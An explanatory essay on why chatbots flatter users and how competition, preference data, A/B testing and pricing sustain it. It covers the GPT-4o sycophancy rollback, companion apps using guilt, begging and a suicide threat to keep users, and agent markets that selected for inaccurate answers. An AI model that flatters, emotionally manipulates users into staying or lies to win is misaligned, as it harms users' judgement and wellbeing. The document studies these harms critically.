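Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do with one that condemned them. In the example, these chatbots are at 6 and 0, and the flattering one wins easily. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a neutral one. If the supportive chatbot was at 7, it would beat the neutral one by 4.9 to 4.1. But it would lose narrowly to an ordinary chatbot at 6, as happened in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

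The numbers are invented, but they show how users can be harmed by the present amount of flattery even if they don't want more. A lab at 6 would gain nothing by moving to 7, and would lose 0.9 of appeal by moving to 3, even though its users would be better off there. Competition would therefore hold the market at 6. Biologists call this stabilising selection, as when babies of medium weight survive better than very small or very large ones.

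A smaller correction, from 6 to 5, would lower appeal by only 0.1, because the appeal curve is almost flat near its peak, and would raise benefit by 0.5. If the real market looks like this, labs can reduce flattery a little without losing many customers, and they would find it hard to blame competition if they didn't.

We don't know that the usual level of flattery is exactly the one users prefer most. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a chatbot with more flattery than usual but not one with less. If people preferred a less flattering version to the usual one, the usual level would already be too high even for commercial purposes.

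### Measuring the curve

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly measured a curve like this for a related trait, "relationship-seeking", in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The trait covers warmth, humour, claims to have feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. A chatbot can show all of these without agreeing with the user, so relationship-seeking isn't the same as sycophancy, but both help a product win approval.

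They adjusted the trait by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it wrote, a technique called steering. At a strength of −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was unaltered, and at +1 it tried hard to befriend the user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People found the chatbot most engaging at a friendliness setting of +0.5 and found the friendliest setting off-putting. They rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

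Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about 0.28, below the level users found most appealing. Labs that made their models friendlier would have been moving towards what users liked, and may still have room to go further.

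This needn't conflict with the flat trend in Conlon and Schwardmann's data. Their study measured slanted advice, while Kirk and colleagues measured companionable behaviour, and the two covered different years. A lab might make its model chattier without changing how balanced its arguments are.

### Quarrels, savings accounts and long use

How much flattery users prefer probably depends on the topic, and they could easily prefer more of it when discussing a quarrel than when doing their taxes. Someone estimating a tax bill loses money if the chatbot just agrees with them, and may find out quite soon. But a user who has fallen out with a friend may want comfort more than a correct verdict.

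None of these studies properly tests whether people want more flattery when they seek personal advice. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts but had no ordinary or neutral chatbot for comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann had an ordinary chatbot but few topics that people take personally, and they warn that flattery may work differently where someone's identity is involved. Their participants were also less keen to consult the AI on moral decisions than on others. The finding that people don't want more flattery is therefore well supported for practical decisions but only a guess for personal advice.

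Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used the chatbots for only a few minutes at a time, in a single session of about an hour. Over several months, a version that seemed slightly annoying at first might become a habit, or it might become more annoying.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, while a control group had none. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more understanding and helpful than people with the neutral one did. Their sense that it understood them also grew, so the appeal of agreement lasted through the three weeks. The topics favoured this result, because the researchers deliberately chose situations in which the user was doing something possibly unwise.

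In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold chatbots more.

But users stayed attached even as their enjoyment faded. Those with friendlier chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less.

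How much customers want to keep using a product may matter more to a company than how much they enjoy it. A customer who enjoys the product less but misses it when it's gone will probably keep paying for it. Satisfaction surveys would then understate a friendly chatbot's commercial value, and first-session ratings would overstate how much people enjoy it in the long run.

### Is the present level harmful?

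The answer depends on what we compare the ordinary chatbot with. Conlon and Schwardmann found that it did better than no chatbot at all. Talking to it brought people who had started out leaning in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and people made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the two groups to move further apart.

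The researchers' explanation is that even slanted advice contains information, and that people who are used to chatbots allow for the slant. As this explanation predicts, frequent AI users converged more than infrequent users.

The benefit almost vanished when the chatbot was made more sycophantic. People who used this version ended up about as far apart as people who had used no chatbot. Ordinary flattery may therefore also deprive users of help that a franker chatbot would have given them. The groups came closer together on decisions where the AI raised more opposing arguments, which is consistent with this.

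On personal matters, the evidence of harm is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after a chatbot affirmed them than after one condemned them. Part of that gap may come from the condemning chatbot making people more apologetic. In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies measured different outcomes.

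After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised people's standard for feeling understood, so friends and family compared less well with it.

A difference of 0.19 points is small. It would matter more if it kept growing, which a three-week trial can't show, or if it applied to hundreds of millions of people, which nobody has measured. Users are also unlikely to notice such a small harm or connect it with their chatbot, so they won't hold it against the company.

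### Where in training does flattery begin?

Many researchers attribute chatbots' flattery to users' ratings. Labs usually train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate examples of good answers. Preference tuning then adjusts it towards the kind of answer that people, or software used in their place, preferred in side-by-side comparisons. If people prefer flattery, this last stage should teach the model to flatter.

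Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. They ran three tests on every copy, measuring whether it abandoned a correct answer when the user argued with it, echoed the user's opinions, and validated people who asked for personal advice.

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On personal advice, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% as a base model, 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and 73.7% after preference tuning.

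The researchers also scored the training data for signs of sycophancy. Examples from the two stages were about equally sycophantic on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in the other stage.

This argument has a large gap, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the fine-tuning examples came from leading commercial models that had already gone through preference tuning. If a commercial chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings, and a developer then trained an open model on its answers, the flattery would show up in the open model's supervised fine-tuning even though it began with users. The study can't trace flattery inherited this way, through distillation. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the large commercial ones may have developed differently.

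Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 copies of open models from various stages of training and separated how hard a user's claim pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer in the first place. They measured firmness as:

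firmness = ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the answer the user suggests)

If a model gives its own answer an 80% chance and the user's suggestion 10%, its firmness is ln 8, or about 2.1. A claim that lowers this by 2.5 will change its answer. The same claim wouldn't change the answer of a model that began at 95% and 1%, because its firmness is about 4.6. The second model would look less sycophantic in a simple count of changed answers, although the claim lowered both models' firmness by the same amount.

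Every base model deferred to a claim in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Pretraining alone seems to produce this deference, perhaps because professors are right more often in the text that models learn from. By contrast, base models mostly kept their answer when the user doubted it without offering an argument, but every model with further training gave it up more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness.

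Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models gave up correct answers very often, possibly because their test used written replies and rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. The results of both papers indicate that preference tuning isn't necessary for sycophancy, since some models that gave in under a bare objection had received only supervised fine-tuning.

### Do people's ratings reward flattery?

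*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three public collections of human comparisons between AI answers. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the user was right and the model should have agreed.

The average hides differences between the three collections. Chatbot Arena comes closest to consumers choosing a product, because people on this public site put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. When users there made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, whose organisers recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, the gap was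 −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. People seem to reward flattery more when they judge answers to their own questions, on the subjects where flattery is hardest to check.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two ways developers can add sycophancy without users' votes. One is to have an AI grade answers during training for qualities such as empathy or supportiveness. In a test on one small model, emphasising such values instead of playing them down raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible effect rather than a typical one. The second way is to show the model a profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Features that let a chatbot remember its users could have a similar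 effect, even if the underlying model never changes.

### How much blame belongs to users?

Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices about training data may be more responsible for flattery than users' preferences are. They therefore reject the defence that flattery comes entirely from users' ratings and that companies have only given people what they asked for. They also argue that developers gain from the extra engagement while users bear most of the risk.

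Developers did choose the data, but the origin of a trait doesn't explain why it lasts. A mutation can arise by chance and still spread because it helps the animal to breed. Similarly, a model might pick up flattery from its fine-tuning examples, and the lab might then keep it because users come back more often. The choice among three chatbots suggests that users would put some pressure on a lab that removed flattery completely.

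The lab still decides how to respond to that pressure. It can see its models' test results, run comparisons over several months and choose what to train on next. Its users can judge a model only by the conversation in front of them, and some mistake flattery for objectivity. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user's side, so someone who wanted frank advice could have switched companies several times without finding a model that gave it by default.

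## What happened when companies tuned chatbots to user approval and engagement?

Labs can find out how users respond to a more flattering model before releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI ran live tests of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users liked the new version, but some OpenAI staff thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

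### The April 2025 update

The last stage of ChatGPT's training favours answers that score well on several measures, called reward signals, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

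An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w, the totals are:

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins once w is above one third. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone raises w only to 0.3, but both together raise it to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins. Engineers who tested the changes separately would have seen no problem.

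OpenAI also selected among finished models, in addition to training them. Its engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

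This is rare evidence of what users did rather than what they said they would do. But the article doesn't give the size of the increase, and HH may have had other attractions, since Altman said the update improved intelligence as well as personality. OpenAI's own accounts mention that testers liked the update but not return rates.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's subjective doubts, and it chose to rely on the test results.

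The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI selected against HH in response to complaints, before customers had much time to leave. But it didn't select very strongly against flattery. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. Some of the flattery stayed in the default model because going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in maths, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep.

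### Why did the live tests look so good?

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy praise for a few days and then tire of it. The users who complained may also have been unusual, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as the most vocal. Or flattery may be less convincing in public, where screenshots from strangers show that the chatbot calls everybody a genius. A user can't tell this from a single conversation. Nobody has published data that would distinguish between these explanations.

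A/B tests are also bad at finding rare harms. After GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would contain about seven such people. If a new version made these signs 50% more common, the test would contain ten or eleven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, the same increase would have meant another 280,000 people with these signs.

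A company that judges a chatbot by how often users return can count harm as success. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but a company that measures daily use will count these users as its greatest successes either way.

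After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results were good. It had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That extra weight should help with flattery that people tire of, but less with flattery they still like after several weeks.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that the problem is general, because A/B tests are the industry's standard check on new versions and usually measure retention. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025. A lab can use such software to test for accuracy instead, but the quality of advice is much harder to measure than return visits.

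### What do public leaderboards reward?

In April 2025, LMArena, which runs the public voting site Chatbot Arena, said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, had credited a score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which wasn't the version people could download.

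LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Meta's entry consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version later came 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Style probably explains part of the difference, but the two versions may have differed in other ways. Meta said it experimented with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries.

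*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its comparisons.

Luck could explain some of that gain, since even identical models get slightly different scores from different voters, but it wouldn't produce 100 points with a reasonable number of votes. If ten identical variants each received 3,000 votes in evenly matched comparisons, random error in each score would be about 6 points, and the best would beat the average by only about 10. A 100-point gain would require variants that voters liked to different degrees, so private testing also lets a company find out which style voters prefer.

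LMArena added the downloadable Maverick to its rankings and said it was updating its policies. Meta's share of both new derivatives and open-model traffic had fallen sharply by early 2026, so the high score doesn't seem to have helped the company for long. Users couldn't have kept the crowd-pleasing version in circulation anyway, because they couldn't download it.

### How long did attachment keep GPT-4o in service?

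OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more. Many users found it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints filled Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman conceded that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways.

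OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that Altman announced its return on 12 August, along with further changes to ChatGPT. Only paying customers could use it, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* quotes Altman as saying the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep older models.

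In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said business and education customers could use the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default. The protests therefore kept it available for about six months after it stopped being the default.

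The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o. Only paying users could choose the model, so if one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI had confirmed in September that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. So people who chose GPT-4o for emotional support may not have got it when they most wanted it, and some may have stopped selecting it. Even so, few customers kept using it once they had to select it themselves.

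The protesters were a small group too. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Another 29% objected that OpenAI was violating users' rights or treating them unfairly. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many protesters evidently were attached to GPT-4o, but the sudden loss of choice also angered them, and OpenAI could restore that choice without making its new models warmer.

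Posting peaked around the old model's retirement in February 2026, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. When it reversed course in August 2025, it had just taken the default model away from everyone. By February it had offered replacements for six months and could see that few people still used the old model.

Software developers kept access to GPT-4o much longer than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the model will leave the developer service in January 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI normally promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, whereas ChatGPT users got 15 days. The cost of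 rewriting software may have done more than users' affection to keep GPT-4o available.

GPT-4o's users failed to keep the model available, but OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also says customers can now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, which preserves some of what users liked about GPT-4o.

The campaign was still going in October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights without its training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). If OpenAI agreed, a few thousand enthusiasts could keep the model running for as long as they liked.

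### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, so they have more reason than ChatGPT to discourage people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of these apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

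The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, choose a farewell message and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
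|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

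The hint made people curious, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, so people weren't staying for pleasure. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

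The hint kept people longest and caused no measurable resentment. If a company tried all five tactics and kept whichever lengthened sessions without driving customers away, it would drop the pretend arm-grabbing and keep the hint. Customers' resentment might therefore lead companies to manipulate them more subtly rather than less often.

The companies in the audit don't seem to have carefully optimised their apps' goodbyes. If they had, the apps would presumably hint more often at something the user would miss by leaving. Such hints made up only about 16% of their manipulative replies, while begging and similar appeals made up 21%. Some of the clinginess may come from the characters, since a jealous boyfriend is a stock figure in fiction and some users may enjoy the drama. De Freitas and colleagues put more weight on commercial design and point to the contrast with Flourish. But Flourish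 differs from the other apps in its purpose as well as its finances, so the contrast doesn't establish that commercial design is the cause.

The resentment figures are weaker evidence than the session times, because participants imagined receiving a single message and nobody checked whether real customers left. The neutral reply in that experiment was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the hint look better by comparison. The 82 extra seconds are only about 9% of a 15-minute chat, and the gain might shrink once users have seen the same hint repeatedly.

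In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a study of longer relationships, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had dated AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study shows that users may put up with such behaviour for some time, but its sample was small and recruited partly through online forums, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

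### Does it matter how the company charges?

A longer conversation is worth more to some companies than to others. Suppose a customer sends n messages a month, each costing the company c to answer, and a fraction x of customers leave each month. The average customer then stays for 1/x months and is worth:

subscription at a flat fee F: (F − cn) / x

pay-per-use at a price p per message: (p − c)n / x

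advertising that earns a per message: (a − c)n / x

ChatGPT's basic subscription cost $20 a month in August 2025. The other numbers here are invented. If each customer sends 500 messages a month, each message costs the company one cent, and 5% of customers leave each month, a subscriber is worth $300 on average. Under the same assumptions, a user of an ad-funded app that earns two cents a message is worth $100.

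Suppose the company adopts a trick that makes people send 9% more messages. The subscriber's value drops to $291, and the ad-funded user's rises to $109. If the trick annoys people and 6% leave each month instead of 5%, the ad-funded user is worth only $91. If it makes people attached and only 4% leave, the subscriber's value rises to $364. A flat fee therefore removes the company's incentive to lengthen sessions but leaves a large incentive to make people reluctant to cancel.

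In theory, charging by the message creates the same incentive as advertising. But customers see the bill, so they have a reason to object when a chatbot wastes their time.

The companion apps are too few to test this properly. Of the five manipulative apps, three carried adverts. Two of those had the highest rates (PolyBuzz at 59% and Talkie at 57%), and the third had the lowest (Chai at 13.5%). Replika and Character.ai, which had no adverts, were in between. All five sold premium features, so none depended on adverts alone.

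OpenAI pursued engagement even though each extra message from a subscriber cost it money. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Free users may later subscribe, and OpenAI needed growth to justify its valuation to investors. A flat fee therefore protects less against engagement-seeking than the sums above suggest, because investors may reward growth that customers don't directly pay for.

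OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but people also return to products they are attached to, and the number of daily users doesn't show why they came back.

### Lawsuits and rules

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August, and by late November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died.

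After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This makes engagement a legal risk, because encouraging people to keep talking can also make the safeguards less reliable.

OpenAI has since added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents whose children talk about harming themselves. It's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because the company had been working on sycophancy since the spring. Commercial pressure also continued. In mid-October, the same month Turley warned about competition, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

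Regulators have dealt with similar tactics in dating apps. Match Group notified people that somebody liked them to get them to return or subscribe. Chen and Hiniker report that the company is now under a permanent US Federal Trade Commission order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A similar order might stop a companion chatbot from begging customers not to leave, but it would be harder to apply to one that only hints it has more to say. Ordinary people seem to make the same distinction. When De Freitas and colleagues asked whether a company deserved to be sued over its chatbot's goodbye, pretending to restrain the user scored 37 out of 100, while hinting at more to say and replying neutrally both scored 17.

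Everyday flattery is even less likely to end up in court. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to results quoted by Willison, 9% of the conversations included sycophancy, as did 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People who get bad relationship advice because of a chatbot's sycophancy would struggle to prove that the advice harmed them, and most would never think to sue.

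## Can competition favour harmful traits that nobody pays for?

ChatGPT's April 2025 update flattered people partly because their ratings rewarded flattery. But a harmful trait that nobody rewards can also become common if it tends to accompany something people pay for. This is called a correlated response. In October 2026, researchers produced a correlated response in AI agents by charging the agents for every token they wrote. The resulting agents got nine in ten sums wrong.

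Other researchers report that competition makes AI agents lie, keep prices high or interfere with each other. These results have several causes, and only some of them involve selection.

### How selection on one trait moves another

If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the offspring will be heavier than the previous generation's average, but usually by less than their parents were, because weight depends partly on things that aren't inherited. Under the standard rule for one trait, the change in the average equals the parents' advantage times the trait's heritability (Rogers 2023, *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*).

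Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, extended the rule to several traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

- Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next.
- β, the selection gradient, lists how much relative fitness changes when one trait rises by one unit and the others stay the same.
- G is a table of inherited variation. Its diagonal entries give the heritable variance of each trait, and the other entries give the covariances, or how far the inherited parts of two traits vary together.

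With two traits, the equation becomes:

change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₂₂β₂ + G₁₂β₁

The last term in each line is the correlated response. The dispute over whether breeding AI for intelligence makes it harder to control is about this term.

Suppose two traits are each standardised to a variance of 1 and have a covariance of 0.82. If selection acts directly only on the first trait, pushing it down with a strength of 0.5, that trait falls by 0.5 in a generation. The second trait also falls, by 0.82 × 0.5, or 0.41, because it covaries with the first.

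As with capability and control, holding the second trait steady would slow the change in the first, here by about two thirds.

A correlated response can outweigh direct selection. Biologists measured 634 of Darwin's finches in 1976, and only 15% survived to 1977. According to LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, heavier birds and those with deeper bills were more likely to survive. Among birds of equal weight and bill depth, those with shorter bills seem to have been slightly more likely to survive. Average bill length still rose from 10.63 millimetres to 10.95 in the next generation, because birds that inherit deep bills tend to inherit long ones.

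Experiments show directly that selecting on one trait can change another. In a study of stalk-eyed flies that LibreTexts describes, a biologist bred males that had unusually long or short eye-stalks for their body size with females picked at random. After ten generations the females had changed too, with an average ratio of eye-stalk to body length of 0.90 in the long-stalked lines and 0.82 in the short-stalked ones.

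### A market that charged for every token

Pilgrim and colleagues did something similar in their arithmetic market. Each round, they gave all twenty agents in a population the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and a tool for submitting an answer. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

One market charged agents 500 for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens, while the other charged 1 per token and nothing for wrong answers. Reworded copies of profitable agents' system prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents, and nothing else passed on. The agents and the model that reworded the prompts had no information about how the market paid. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

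| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral, with no money | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Careful agents couldn't last in the second market. An agent that used 443 tokens a round, the final average in the first market, would have lost 343 units a round and gone bankrupt in its third. The surviving prompts in the second market contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Those in the market that fined mistakes included instructions to double-check calculations and work step by step.

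The neutral condition tests whether rewording alone could produce these trends. A model that rewrites a prompt might tend to add advice about careful reasoning, which would raise accuracy even if accuracy brought no advantage. The researchers therefore removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts, so success did not affect which prompts survived. In the Price equation, the only remaining sources of change are differences between parents and offspring, and chance.

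The rise from 38% to 67% wasn't statistically significant, but ten runs were too few to rule out a real bias towards longer, more careful answers. If there was one, about half of the 57-point rise in the first market might have happened without selection. Such a bias had more chances to build up in the neutral populations, which had about 48 replacements per run, compared with 19 in the first market.

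The evidence for the fall in accuracy is stronger. Accuracy in the token market ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection for short answers seems to have outweighed any tendency in the other direction. This selection was also by far the strongest in the experiment. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

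Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82, the figure used in the example above. Among the neutral agents alone they correlated at 0.78, so the market didn't create the correlation. The model gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out the steps.

That 0.82 only approximates the entry in G, because it describes how the agents behaved, and G includes only what they pass on. Agents in different rounds faced different problems, and a model's output varies randomly between attempts, so some agents will have written more and scored higher for reasons their copies didn't inherit. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, regards this separation of selection from inheritance as the lasting contribution of Lande and Arnold's paper.

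In animals, the observed correlation between two traits can differ a lot from the genetic correlation. Crespel, Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*, tested about 800 zebrafish from 36 families. Fish with faster metabolisms tended to take more risks and be less sociable, but there was little sign that they inherited these traits together, so breeding for metabolism would probably not change the behaviour. The observed correlation can also understate the genetic one. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* reports an observed correlation of −0.46 between aggression and docility in blue tit chicks, but a genetic correlation of −0.75.

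Pilgrim and colleagues have published their data, so someone could estimate G more closely by checking how well a parent's token use predicts its copies' accuracy. Uncertainty about G affects how large a change we should predict in the next such market, but the researchers observed the fall in accuracy directly.

### The same selection can favour generosity or meanness

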